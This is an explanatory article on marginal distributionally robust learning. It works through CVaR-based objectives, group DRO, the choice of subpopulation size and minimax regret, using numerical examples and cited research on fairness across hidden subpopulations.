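# Marginal distributionally robust learning: training for the hardest fraction of the data instead of the worst conditional risk

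## Why can a model with low average error fail minority groups?

Marginal distributionally robust learning is a machine-learning method that trains a predictor to keep its average error low on every part of a population above a chosen size, including parts nobody has identified. The name comes from *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020), which called its approach marginal distributionally robust optimisation, or marginal DRO. The method addresses a weakness of ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the data, so a small group has little effect on the result.

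A predictor is a rule with adjustable parameters, written θ, that takes an input X and returns a guess about an outcome Y. For a lender, X might be the contents of a loan application and Y whether the applicant repays. A loss function measures how wrong each guess is, for example by assigning 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one, or by squaring the distance between the guess and the truth. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training examples.

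The loss on a single example depends partly on chance. Suppose a group of applicants submit identical forms, and 30% of them will default, but the predictor outputs "repay" for all of them. Each applicant's loss is 0 or 1, and the average is 0.3. This average is the conditional risk at that input, which is the expected loss over the randomness that remains in Y once X is fixed. We can also condition on a few chosen attributes Z, such as age and region, instead of the whole input.

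### The arithmetic of averages

Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the data, and a predictor errs on 4% of the majority and 40% of the minority. Its average error is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.8%, which looks low. Reducing the minority's error rate to match the majority's would only lower the average to 4%.

A second predictor errs on 5% of the majority and 22% of the minority. Most people would probably prefer it, but its average error is higher, at 5.85%, so ERM selects the first. With these proportions, one percentage point of error in the majority raises the average as much as 19 points in the minority.

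A model can fail a minority group that makes up almost half of the data. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) considered two groups of users, one located at −1 and the other at 1, and a model that must choose a single point. Each user's loss is their distance from that point, so choosing 0 gives both groups a loss of 1. But as soon as one group outnumbers the other, the point with the lowest average loss is the larger group's location. If the split is 51 to 49, moving from 0 to that location lowers the average loss from 1 to 0.98 but doubles the smaller group's loss from 1 to 2. Hashimoto and colleagues call a low average loss combined with a high loss in some small group "representation disparity". Their leading example is speech recognition, where systems with high overall accuracy make systematically more errors on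 minority accents.

None of this happens when one setting of the parameters is best for everybody. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give such a case: a linear regression where the linear model is correct and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. There the parameters that minimise the average loss also minimise the robust objectives that they study. The conflict arises when the model is too simple to fit all groups at once, so that better predictions for some people mean worse predictions for others. (A small group may also supply too few examples to learn from, which is a separate difficulty and one that reweighting the data does not cure.)

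### Groups that nobody has recorded

When the groups are known, a method called group DRO measures the loss in each group and trains the model to reduce the largest. It requires a group label on every training example, which is often unavailable. Users of an online service seldom state their ethnicity or dialect, and Duchi and colleagues point to privacy concerns in language identification and video analysis that keep such information out of the data.

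The law sometimes forbids asking which group a person belongs to. According to *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of the FDIC's bank examination manual, US lenders may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, apart from narrow exceptions such as a test of the lender's own compliance. But many lenders must collect data on race, ethnicity and sex for certain home loans and certain small-business credit, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5*, part of the official commentary on the same regulation. A bank may therefore hold these labels for its mortgage applicants but not for its credit-card applicants.

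The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to let providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a, which appears in *AI Act Documents*, describes such processing as exceptional and requires safeguards, and providers who are allowed to use the data must still obtain it.

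Even with complete records, someone must still decide what the groups are. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, examined a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a common blood thinner, from genetic, demographic and clinical data. They found large differences in error across combinations of age and race that neither attribute showed by itself, so checking the two separately would have missed the patients for whom the model did worst. Checking every combination is impractical because the number of groups grows too fast. Five attributes with four values each give 1,024 groups, most of them with very few members, and attributes such as income have no natural boundaries.

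### A hidden subpopulation

Marginal DRO replaces the list of groups with an assumption about size. Write P_X for the distribution of inputs in the whole population, and suppose that it is a mixture:

P_X = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, where a is at least α.

An input comes from the subpopulation Q with probability a, and otherwise from the rest, Q′. Nobody observes which of the two it came from or knows what Q looks like. The modeller chooses only α, the size of the smallest subpopulation that the predictor should serve well. Li and colleagues suggest setting α to the share of a known group. To protect patients of every race aged 50 or over in the warfarin data, they use 5%, the share of the rarest such group. The aim is then good performance on all subpopulations of at least that size, whatever defines them.

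Under this assumption, no input can be more than 1/α times as common in Q as in the population, because the subpopulation cannot contain more people with a given input than the whole population does (aQ(x) ≤ P_X(x)). With α = 5%, the limit is 20 times.

Moving from the whole population to Q changes how often each input occurs. If the distribution of outcomes for each input stays the same, statisticians call the change a covariate shift ("covariate" is another word for input). A hospital that begins to see older patients undergoes a covariate shift if patients with the same records respond to treatment as before. Duchi and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a covariate shift where human annotators produce Y by looking at X. They doubt the assumption for predictions of reoffending, where unrecorded circumstances such as income may affect the outcome and differ between groups.

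In much of the older work on covariate shift, the modeller has a sample of inputs from the new population and gives more weight to the training examples that resemble it. With a hidden subpopulation, the modeller has no such sample and has to train for every Q that the assumption allows.

### The game against an adversary

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) handles this by treating training as a game. The learner chooses a predictor. An adversary inspects it and then reweights the data, within set limits, to make the average loss as large as possible. The learner's aim is the predictor whose loss after this reweighting is smallest:

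minimise over θ the maximum, over all permitted distributions Q, of the expected loss under Q.

The learner's objective depends on how much the adversary can reweight the data. It is the average loss, as in ERM, if the adversary can't change the weights, and the largest loss in the data if the adversary can put all the weight on a single example. Requiring a subpopulation of size at least α falls between these extremes, because the adversary can then multiply any example's weight by at most 1/α.

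Suppose ten examples have losses of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 16. With equal weights of one tenth, the average loss is 4. If α is 20%, the adversary can raise any weight to at most one half. The weighted average is highest, at 12, when the adversary puts half the weight on 16 and half on 8.

That figure is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of the list at level α = 20%, the average of its worst fifth. At α = 100% the CVaR is the ordinary average, 4, and at 10% it is the largest loss, 16. When α does not correspond to a whole number of entries, the smallest loss included counts only in part. At 25%, for example, the three largest losses get weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the CVaR is 10.4.

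### Origins in finance and in fairness research

CVaR comes from managing investment risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev wanted portfolios that would not lose too much in bad times, so they looked at the worst 10%, 5% or 1% of possible losses in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999; published in *The Journal of Risk* in 2000). "Conditional" here means "given that the loss is above the cut-off". It is unrelated to the conditional risk defined earlier.

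Their practical contribution was a formula that makes CVaR easy to minimise:

CVaR = the minimum over η of [η + (1/α) × the average of max(loss − η, 0)].

Only the part of a loss above the threshold η counts. For the ten losses with α = 20%, a threshold of 3 gives 12.5, a threshold of 10 gives 13, and a threshold of 8 gives 12, which is the minimum and the correct CVaR. The search over η identifies the worst fifth, so there is no need to find it beforehand. The same search can also adjust the portfolio. If the loss is a convex function of the portfolio (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is a global one), the combined problem is also convex.

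Machine learning researchers applied the idea to groups of people instead of portfolios. Duchi and Namkoong explained that the CVaR of a predictor's losses equals the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size α. In the same year, Hashimoto and colleagues used DRO to protect groups without needing group labels. They also argued that the harm to these groups can grow as a system is retrained. People whom the system serves badly tend to stop using it, so they contribute less data, the next version serves their group worse, and more of them leave.

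Hashimoto and colleagues simulated this loop with two groups. A single rule could classify both groups well, but the best rule for either group alone did no better than chance on the other. Users left in proportion to their group's error rate. Under ERM, both groups began with similar, high accuracy, but random fluctuations caused one to fall behind, and in most runs its accuracy was dropping rapidly after about 300 rounds. Under DRO, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

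Hashimoto and colleagues also tested an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk retyped tweets using the system and then rated it. The researchers used 1,000 such responses to estimate how user numbers would change over time. DRO raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and its retention rate from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight loss for the majority. The evidence is encouraging but rather indirect, because the workers were copying assigned tweets and the long-run dynamics were simulated.

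Hashimoto and colleagues called their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, since the minority implied by the worst-case weights may differ from the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination. They also noted that corrupted or noisy examples can look just like a minority group. The method's adversary reweighted individual examples by loss, and a high loss may reflect either an unlucky outcome or a person the model serves badly.

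Marginal DRO addresses that last problem by letting the adversary reweight only the inputs, so it cannot pick out the unlucky outcomes among people whose inputs are the same. The method still averages over the worst fraction, but it averages conditional risks instead of individual losses. The ten entries in the list would now stand for ten equally common kinds of applicant, each with its own expected loss, instead of ten individual applicants. Duchi and colleagues named the method in a paper first posted in 2020 and revised in 2022, and published the journal version in *Operations Research* in 2023.

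## What does marginal distributionally robust learning optimise?

The aim of marginal DRO is a predictor that does as well as possible on its own worst subpopulation. The permitted subpopulations are all the distributions Q that can make up a share of at least α in the mixture described earlier. If r(x) denotes the conditional risk at input x, the objective is to

minimise over θ the maximum, over all permitted Q, of the average of r(X) under Q.

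This maximum is the predictor's marginal value at α. r(x) averages over outcomes before the adversary chooses Q. Q can be a group that no one would recognise, such as a random half of one kind of applicant together with all of another kind, as long as it is large enough.

### An example with four types of input

Suppose that there are only four types of input and that every loss is 0 or 1, so the conditional risk of a type is the error rate on it. Two predictors, f and g, perform as follows:

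| Input type | Share of population | Error rate of f | Error rate of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Average | | 0.268 | 0.278 |

Let α be 0.2. For both predictors the three hardest types are B, C and D, which together make up exactly 20% of the population. Within that fifth, B has a share of 0.15/0.20 = 75%, C has 20% and D has 5%. The marginal values are therefore

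f: 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.54

g: 0.75 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.39.

ERM would choose f, and marginal DRO would choose g, even though g has the higher worst conditional risk (0.95 against 0.90). Choosing g raises the average error by one percentage point and lowers the error rate in the worst fifth by 15 points. The marginal value is also the highest error rate that any subpopulation of 20% or more can have, however we combine the four types. It is 39% for g and 54% for f.

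### Deriving the formula

We can find the worst fifth by hand when there are four types, but continuous inputs give infinitely many candidate subpopulations, and the maximum over all of them is awkward to compute. This maximum equals a minimum over a single number, which we can show in three steps.

Each subpopulation can be described by weights w(x) = Q(x)/P_X(x), the factor by which input x becomes more or less common. These weights average 1 over the population, and none exceeds the limit of 1/α found earlier. Duchi and colleagues prove the converse, that multiplying P_X by any weights between 0 and 1/α that average 1 gives a subpopulation Q of size α. This is because the remainder, P_X − αQ, is nowhere negative and has total mass 1 − α, so dividing it by 1 − α gives a proper distribution Q′ for the rest of the population. Choosing a subpopulation is therefore the same as choosing weights.

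Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, writes the same problem in terms of shares when the number of types is finite. A type with share p in the population may have any share up to p/α after the reweighting, as long as the new shares add up to 1. In our example, the limits are 0.75 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.05 for D. The limit for A is 4, which has no effect because a share cannot exceed 1.

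The second step is to find the worst weights. Suppose the adversary gives some weight to an easy input while a harder one is still below its limit. Moving weight from the easy input to the harder one raises the average, so the first choice can't have been the worst. The adversary therefore starts with the hardest inputs, gives each the full weight of 1/α, and works downwards until the weights average 1. At that point the hardest α of the population has weight 1/α and everyone else has weight 0. (A type that straddles the boundary gets something in between.)

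The third step brings in the threshold η. Choose any number η and any permitted weights. Because the weights average 1, we can subtract η inside the average and add it back outside:

E[w·r] = η + E[w·(r − η)] ≤ η + (1/α) E[max(r − η, 0)].

Here E denotes the average over the population. The inequality holds because the right-hand side drops the negative terms and gives every positive term the largest possible weight. So each η provides an upper bound on what the adversary can achieve. The bound is exact if the weights equal 1/α wherever r is above η and 0 wherever r is below it. The worst weights from the second step have this form when η sits at the edge of the hardest fraction. Therefore

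marginal value = the minimum over η of [η + (1/α) E[max(r(X) − η, 0)]].

This is the CVaR formula from finance, with conditional risks in place of individual losses. It is the dual of the original maximisation problem.

We can check it on f with η = 0.5. Type C exceeds the threshold by 0.1 and type D by 0.4, so the average excess is 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.008. Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.04, and adding η gives 0.54, as before. A threshold of 0.1 gives 0.94 and a threshold of 0.6 gives 0.615, both above 0.54.

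Any threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 also gives 0.54. Raising η by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and lowers the second by that amount times the share of people above η, divided by α. The two changes cancel when exactly 20% of the population lies above η. This holds throughout the range because no type has a conditional risk between 0.2 and 0.5. Londschien points out that the best thresholds may therefore form an interval. The (1 − α)-quantile, the level that a share 1 − α of the conditional risks do not exceed, is always a valid choice, and for f it is 0.2.

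The formula lets the learner search for θ and η together, as an investor can for a portfolio and its threshold. The combined problem is again convex if the loss is convex in θ, because a conditional risk is an average of losses. If all losses lie between 0 and M, the search for η can stay in that range. The learner still cannot compute r(x) directly, because real data usually contain only one outcome per input.

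### Which attributes can shift?

So far the adversary has been free to reweight on every detail of the input, which is sometimes more than we want. Duchi and colleagues mention collections of photographs taken mostly in western Europe and the United States, where a developer may want even performance across locations and care less about other differences between the pictures. We can treat the location as the input and everything else in the photograph as part of the outcome. The mathematics stays the same, and the conditional risk is now the average loss at each location.

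Li and colleagues write Z for the attributes that define the subpopulations. Z can include information that the predictor never receives, such as the year in which a satellite took an image. How much the choice matters is clear from f, again with α = 0.2:

| What Z records | Conditional risks of f | Marginal value of f |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.268 for everyone | 0.268 |
| Whether the type is in {A, B} or in {C, D} | 0.247 and 0.66 | 0.35 |
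| The exact type | 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.54 |
| The exact type and the outcome | 0 or 1 for each individual | 1 |

In the last row, Z = (X, Y), so no randomness is left to average over and the conditional risk is the individual loss. This case is joint DRO, and its value is 1 because more than a fifth of all predictions are wrong.

A finer Z can never lower the value, because the adversary can reproduce any weighting of coarse groups by giving the same weight to every type within a group. More generally, *On the extension property of dilatation monotone risk measures* (2020) defines a risk measure as "dilatation monotone" if replacing a random quantity by its averages within groups never raises its risk.

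A lower objective value is not a good enough reason to prefer a coarse Z. In the second row of the table, types B, C and D together still make up 20% of the population, and f still errs on 54% of them, but the objective is 0.35. This is because the adversary can change the balance between {A, B} and {C, D} but can't separate B from A. Using a coarse Z means assuming that the composition of each group stays fixed. Whether that is reasonable depends on the application, and probably on how much is known about the groups.

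For the warfarin data, Li and colleagues let Z be the entire list of patient characteristics. They call this extra conservative but justify it by arguing that a dosing rule should be safe for every patient, whatever their genes or existing conditions. In their other application, a model sorts satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. Defining subpopulations by region and year gave less pessimistic results than using all the recorded information about each image plus its true label. Adding the label to region and year made measured performance drop sharply again, because some kinds of land use are much harder to recognise than others. An analyst who includes the label seeks protection against a change in the mix of land uses, which covariate shift alone does not cover.

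Z can also be the source of the data, such as a hospital, a day or a region. Londschien calls these sources environments and warns that ranking them by risk can put a noisy environment in the hardest fraction even if the model is already as good there as it could be. With squared error, the risk in an environment is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. The average error shows how far the predictor is systematically off, but the variance may be mostly noise that no predictor could remove. Marginal DRO in general has the same problem. Averaging over outcomes removes the luck of individual cases, but inputs with unpredictable outcomes still have a high conditional risk. Londschien's method applies CVaR only to the squared average errors and takes an ordinary average of the variances.

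### How small a group should α protect?

Li and colleagues take α from the share of a known group, as in the warfarin data. They also consider setting it by policy, for instance by requiring good performance on every subpopulation that makes up at least 20% of the data.

If we can't settle on a subpopulation size, we can set the largest acceptable loss and ask how small a subpopulation can get before its loss might exceed that level. Li and colleagues call this size a certificate of robustness. Suppose an error rate of up to 45% is acceptable in the four-type example. Predictor g meets this standard on every subpopulation that makes up at least 8% of the population. For f, the minimum is 27.2%.

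The exact value of α may matter less than expected. In the example, g has the lower marginal value for every α between 1.25% and 80%. Above 80%, the objective is close to the plain average, which is lower for f. Below 1.25%, nearly all the weight falls on type D, where f is slightly better.

A small α also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 people and α = 5%, the hardest fraction contains only 50 of them, and the learner has to identify them. Duchi and colleagues' bounds on the estimation error grow in proportion to 1/α. Li and colleagues likewise advise considering the dataset's size relative to the complexity of Z.

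Duchi and colleagues used fairly large values of α in their experiments: 0.15 for predicting wine quality, 0.3 for judging word similarity, and 0.4 for predicting reoffending. In a simulation where the true minority made up 15% of the data, they trained with α = 0.3, twice the minority's share. The loss on worst-case groups of various sizes stayed within 1.2 times that of an ideal model built with knowledge of the two groups. This is only one simulation, but it suggests that training can tolerate a rough guess at the minority's size.

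Li and colleagues average the marginal value over a range of sizes α, with more weight on the sizes that matter most. The simplest version mixes the marginal value at one α with the ordinary average. With α = 0.2 and equal weights, this mixture is 0.404 for f and 0.334 for g. Under mild conditions, the worst case over a set of such weighted averages can reproduce any risk measure that depends only on the distribution of the conditional risks and satisfies the standard axioms of "coherence" from finance. One of these axioms requires that raising every loss never lowers the risk.

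### Softer limits on the reweighting

Nothing in the original objective distinguishes an input just above the threshold from one far above it, since both get the weight 1/α. Duchi and colleagues also study a version in which the weight rises with the excess. It replaces the average excess in the formula by a higher moment:

the minimum over η of [η + (1/α) (E[max(r(X) − η, 0)^p])^(1/p)], with p greater than 1.

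Setting p = 1 would recover the original. With p = 2, the formula squares each excess before averaging and takes the square root afterwards, so large excesses count for more.

This corresponds to replacing the adversary's cap of 1/α on each weight with the looser requirement that the average of w^q be at most (1/α)^q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p = 2 and α = 0.2, the average squared weight can be at most 25. Any weights that respect the old cap of 5 also meet this limit, but the adversary can now exceed 5 on some inputs by staying lower on others. It can put all the weight on a group whose share is only α^p, which here is 4%.

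This looser limit makes the objective more demanding. With p = 2, the value of f rises from 0.54 to about 0.72 and that of g from 0.39 to 0.65. For both predictors, type D now gets nearly half the weight, up from 5%, although it makes up just 1% of the population. The new value is never below the marginal value, so a guarantee based on it also holds for every subpopulation of size α, but the guarantee may be much more pessimistic than necessary. Duchi and colleagues accept this because the higher-moment version is easier to estimate from data, and they use p = 2 in their experiments on real datasets.

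The same formula has another interpretation in terms of distance. The Rényi divergence of order q measures how far Q is from P_X by

(1/(q − 1)) log E[w^q],

which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as the weights become more uneven. Suppose the adversary may choose any Q whose divergence from P_X is at most Δ, a set known as a Rényi ball. The worst-case average is then the higher-moment formula with exp(Δ/p) in the place of 1/α. For p = 2, a radius of about 3.2 corresponds to α = 0.2. Most people would find it easier to choose a group size than a radius, which is a practical reason to start from α.

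### Two meanings of "marginal"

The marginal distribution of a variable is its distribution without regard to the other variables. Marginal DRO is named after the marginal distribution of the inputs, the only thing the adversary may change.

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, use "marginal" in almost the opposite sense. Their "marginal CVaR" pools all inputs and outcomes and averages the highest individual losses, which is the quantity that joint DRO minimises. For f at the 20% level it equals 1, compared with 0.54 for marginal DRO.

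Löhr and colleagues distinguish the pooled CVaR from two alternatives. The first computes a separate CVaR over the possible outcomes for each input, then averages these over the inputs. They reject it for medical use because small tail risks for most patients could offset a large one for a few. The second averages over the outcomes first, then takes the CVaR across inputs or subgroups, which is the same as marginal DRO. They note its use in fairness research but prefer the pooled version for safety-critical systems, where large errors should be rare across the population, whatever their cause.

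CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk and superquantile. Symbols vary too, and Löhr and colleagues write τ for the size of the tail and use α for something unrelated. When a paper mentions a marginal or conditional tail risk, it is safest to check whether the formula averages over outcomes before or after taking the tail.

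## Why average over the hardest fraction instead of minimising the worst conditional risk?

Marginal DRO averages conditional risks over the hardest α of the population. A simpler aim would be to find the input on which the predictor does worst and reduce the risk there. The quantity to minimise is then the worst conditional risk,

M = the largest value of r(x) over all inputs x.

Population shares play no part in this definition, so an input type that makes up 1% of the data can determine the result as easily as one that makes up 80%. (If inputs vary continuously, each exact input has probability zero, and M is the lowest level that r(X) exceeds with probability zero.)

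In the four-type example, marginal DRO at α = 0.2 selects predictor g, but minimising M selects f, whose error rate on type D is 5 points lower. Type D is only 1% of the population. Types B and C together make up 19%, and the error rate of f is 15 points higher on B and 20 points higher on C. Minimising M would also favour a predictor that errs on 89% of every type over f.

### The worst named group

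In practice the maximum usually runs over a short list of groups instead of over single inputs. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this objective under the name group DRO:

minimise over θ the maximum, over the groups on the list, of the average loss in the group.

The adversary in this formulation may mix the groups in any proportions. Mixing never produces a higher loss than putting all the weight on the worst group, because a weighted average of group losses can't exceed the largest of them.

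The model needs group labels only during training. The groups can be very unequal in size. One of Sagawa and colleagues' datasets contains 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and its smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 members, or 0.9%. If blond men have the highest average loss of any group, the objective equals that loss.

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, illustrate the effect with a linear classifier and two groups. Switching from ERM to group DRO raises accuracy on the minority from 58% to 82% but lowers it on the majority from 97% to 83%. Overall accuracy may well fall, because the majority's smaller loss applies to more examples.

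### Between the average and the maximum

The marginal value at different sizes α connects the ordinary average to the worst conditional risk:

| α | Marginal value of f | Marginal value of g |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.268 | 0.278 |
| 50% | 0.336 | 0.306 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 2% | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| 1% or less | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The marginal value never falls as α decreases, because every subpopulation that is large enough for one α is also large enough for a smaller one. It never exceeds M, since it is an average of conditional risks. For any level t below M, some positive share p of the population has a conditional risk above t. Once α is no larger than p, the adversary can put all the weight on these people, which makes the marginal value greater than t. Since t can be as close to M as we like, the marginal value tends to M as α tends to zero. With finitely many types,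 it equals M once α is no larger than the share of the hardest type.

The same construction works for named groups. The adversary may raise a group's weight to at most 1/α times its share of the data, and the worst weighted average is the CVaR of the group risks. Williamson and Menon (2019) proposed this as a fairness objective in *Fairness risk measures*. They treat the risk of a randomly chosen person's group as a random variable, whose mean is the ordinary average loss. They call a predictor perfectly fair if all groups have the same risk, and they look for predictors whose group risks have a low mean and deviate little from it. CVaR combines these two goals because it is the mean plus the amount by which the average risk of the hardest groups exceeds it. That excess is zero when all groups have equal risk.

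Later work varies the recipe. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) considers a weighted mixture of the average group risk and the CVaR. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) takes the CVaR of fairness gaps, as a more lenient alternative to the largest gap. (Its α runs the other way, so values near 1 are the strict ones.)

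Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026) give a statistical guarantee for objectives of this kind in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*. Their adversary reweights the groups, but no group's weight may exceed 1/α times its weight in a reference distribution, such as the groups' shares in the data. The new weights must also stay within a distance β of the reference, measured by an f-divergence, a general way to compare two distributions (this f is not the predictor f). If β is large enough, only the cap matters, and the objective is the CVaR of the group risks. This equals the average group risk under the reference distribution at α = 1 and tends to the largest group risk, the group DRO objective, as α goes to zero.

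The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayesian theory. The learner begins with a prior distribution over models, uses the data to form a new distribution, and draws the final model from it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true value ≤ measured value + √( average over groups of [D + ln(2k√n_g / δ)] / (2α n_g) ).

Here k is the number of groups, n_g is the number of examples in group g, and the average uses the reference weights. D penalises a final model that is much more probable under the new distribution than under the prior.

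Suppose 1,000 examples split 96% to 4% between two groups, the reference weights match this split, δ is 5%, and D is zero. The square root is then about 0.12 at α = 50%, 0.27 at 10% and 0.84 at 1%. Once α falls to 4%, the smaller group's share, the objective equals the larger of the two group risks. Lowering α further leaves the objective unchanged and weakens the guarantee.

Atbir and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with very unequal classes, treating each class as a group. The rarest class made up between 1% and 8% of the data. They trained small neural networks with six values of α from 1% to 90%. The guarantee was tightest at high α, as the formula implies, but those values did not give the best F-score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. Modellers therefore can't use the guarantee to choose α. The error rates of the classes moved closer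 together or further apart, depending on the dataset and on α. Treating classes as groups did give better F-scores than treating every example as its own group. The evidence is modest, with only three random splits per dataset. It also concerns CVaR over named groups more than marginal DRO, because the groups are outcomes and not kinds of input.

### Which groups does each objective protect?

Let W be the marginal value of a predictor at α, and take any group that we can define by its inputs and that makes up a share m of the population.

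If m is at least α, the group's average risk is at most W, because the group is one of the permitted subpopulations and W is the maximum over all of them.

If m is smaller than α, the adversary can't put all the weight on the group. But it can give each member the full weight of 1/α, so that the group receives m/α of the total, and spread the remainder over other people. Losses are never negative, so the other people contribute at least zero. Therefore

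W ≥ (m/α) × the group's risk, which means that the group's risk ≤ αW/m.

For g, W = 0.39 and α = 0.2, so αW = 0.078. A group with a 10% share therefore has an error rate of at most 78%. The bound reaches 100% at a share of 7.8% and is uninformative for smaller groups, such as type D. For type D, the formula gives 780%, and the actual error rate is 95%.

We can't improve the bound from W alone, because it is exact when everyone outside the group has zero risk, but it is often pessimistic. Evaluating g again at α = 10% shows that no group with a 10% share has an error rate above 43%. A modeller can therefore train at one α and check the finished predictor at smaller ones.

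The worst conditional risk bounds the risk of groups of every size, because an average of conditional risks cannot exceed the largest of them. But the bound is weak, since minimising M selects f, and M then guarantees only that no group has an error rate above 90%.

Group DRO covers the listed groups and any mixture of them, but not the smaller groups inside them. If the listed groups are {A, B} and {C, D}, the largest group risk of f is 0.66, but its risk on type D is 0.90.

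All these statements are about true risks, which we can only estimate. The statements about groups defined by inputs also depend on the assumption of covariate shift.

### The case for the hardest fraction

The most practical argument is that, with one outcome per input and losses of 0 and 1, a single mistake makes the largest observed loss 1. That maximum is therefore the same for f, g and nearly any other predictor.

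Collecting the inputs into small groups helps only partly. Suppose there are 100 groups of ten people and the true error rate is 20% in each. The highest observed rate will usually be 50% or 60% by chance, and a learner that minimises the maximum will focus on whichever group was unluckiest. Averaging over the 20 groups with the highest observed rates reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since their average is about 38%, still well above the true rate.

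The amount of data needed also grows with the number of groups. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* that getting within ε of the lowest possible worst-group risk requires on the order of k/ε² samples for k groups, and that the best methods come within a logarithmic factor of this. That is practical for a handful of groups. If every input is its own group, k has no limit, and the learner needs a further assumption, such as that similar inputs have similar risks.

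A second argument is that a tiny region should not determine the whole model. Minimising the worst conditional risk can put all the weight on type D, whereas marginal DRO at α = 20% limits type D to 5% of the weight, however high its error rate.

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) give an example with a language model, which assigns a probability to each sentence and has a high loss on sentences it gives a low probability. Their hypothetical training data contain only six different sentences, one of them ungrammatical and extremely rare. If α is low enough, the robust solution gives all six the same probability, so the model produces the ungrammatical sentence as often as any other.

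Słowik and Bottou mention an equivalent in real datasets, a group whose data come from bad cameras or recording conditions. This group will have the highest loss whatever the model does, so group DRO amounts to training for it alone. The group gains a little, but performance for everyone else may fall until it is about as bad. Averaging over a hardest fraction much larger than the group would limit this decline.

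### The case for the maximum

The moral argument for the maximum resembles the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. Marginal DRO does not give the least advantaged this priority within the hardest fraction. Replacing f with g raises the error rate on type D from 90% to 95%, yet it improves the objective because B and C gain more in total. A person of type D could reasonably ask why the number of people in B should matter when they were already better off.

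However, Rawls was thinking of broad social positions, such as that of people with low incomes, not the single worst-off individual, so a fairly large hardest fraction may fit his principle about as well as a strict maximum does. The principle also doesn't cover how to act when we can't tell who is worst off, which is normally the case with one outcome per input.

Where the groups are known, the argument from scarce data loses much of its force. With 1,387 blond men, a researcher can measure their error rate to within about three percentage points. At α = 20% marginal DRO promises this group almost nothing. Protecting a group of its size would take an α below 1%, and the learner would then have to guard against every other subpopulation of that size as well, most of which nobody cares about. (In this dataset hair colour is also the outcome, so an adversary who can reweight only inputs might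 not be able to single the group out at all.)

A hospital with a legal duty towards patients with a rare condition is in a similar position. It knows whom it has to protect, but their share of all patients is smaller than any sensible α, and good average performance on the hardest 20% of patients would not fulfil the duty. The remaining weakness of group DRO is that the list of groups may be incomplete. Słowik and Bottou recommend first releasing a system on an experimental basis, examining the cases with the lowest accuracy, and starting again if a vulnerable group turns out to be missing from the list.

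### Noise that no model can remove

Both objectives rank people by their raw risk, so both waste extra weight on people for whom no model could do better. Londschien raised the same problem about noisy environments.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show this with two groups. In the quiet group the outcome is always 0.1. In the noisy group it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The learner must choose one number, either 0.3 or 0.6, as the estimate for both groups, and the loss is the squared error:

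| Estimate | Risk in the quiet group | Risk in the noisy group | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Minimising the largest risk gives an estimate of 0.6. This lowers the risk in the noisy group by 0.03 and raises it in the quiet group by 0.21. Nearly all of the noisy group's risk is unavoidable, because even the perfect estimate of 0.5 has a risk of 0.25 there.

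Averaging over the hardest fraction avoids the mistake only if the noisy group is small. If the group makes up 5% of the population and α is 20%, it fills a quarter of the hardest fraction. The marginal value is then about 0.10 for the estimate 0.3 and 0.25 for 0.6, so marginal DRO selects 0.3. But if the noisy group makes up 20% or more of the population, it fills the whole fraction, and marginal DRO also selects 0.6.

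The remedy is to subtract what no model could avoid. For a distribution Q, define the regret of a predictor as

regret = its risk under Q − the lowest risk that any available predictor achieves under Q.

Agarwal and Zhang use minimax regret, which minimises the largest regret over all permitted distributions. In their example, the estimate 0.3 has regrets of 0 and 0.03, and the estimate 0.6 has regrets of 0.21 and 0, so minimax regret selects 0.3.

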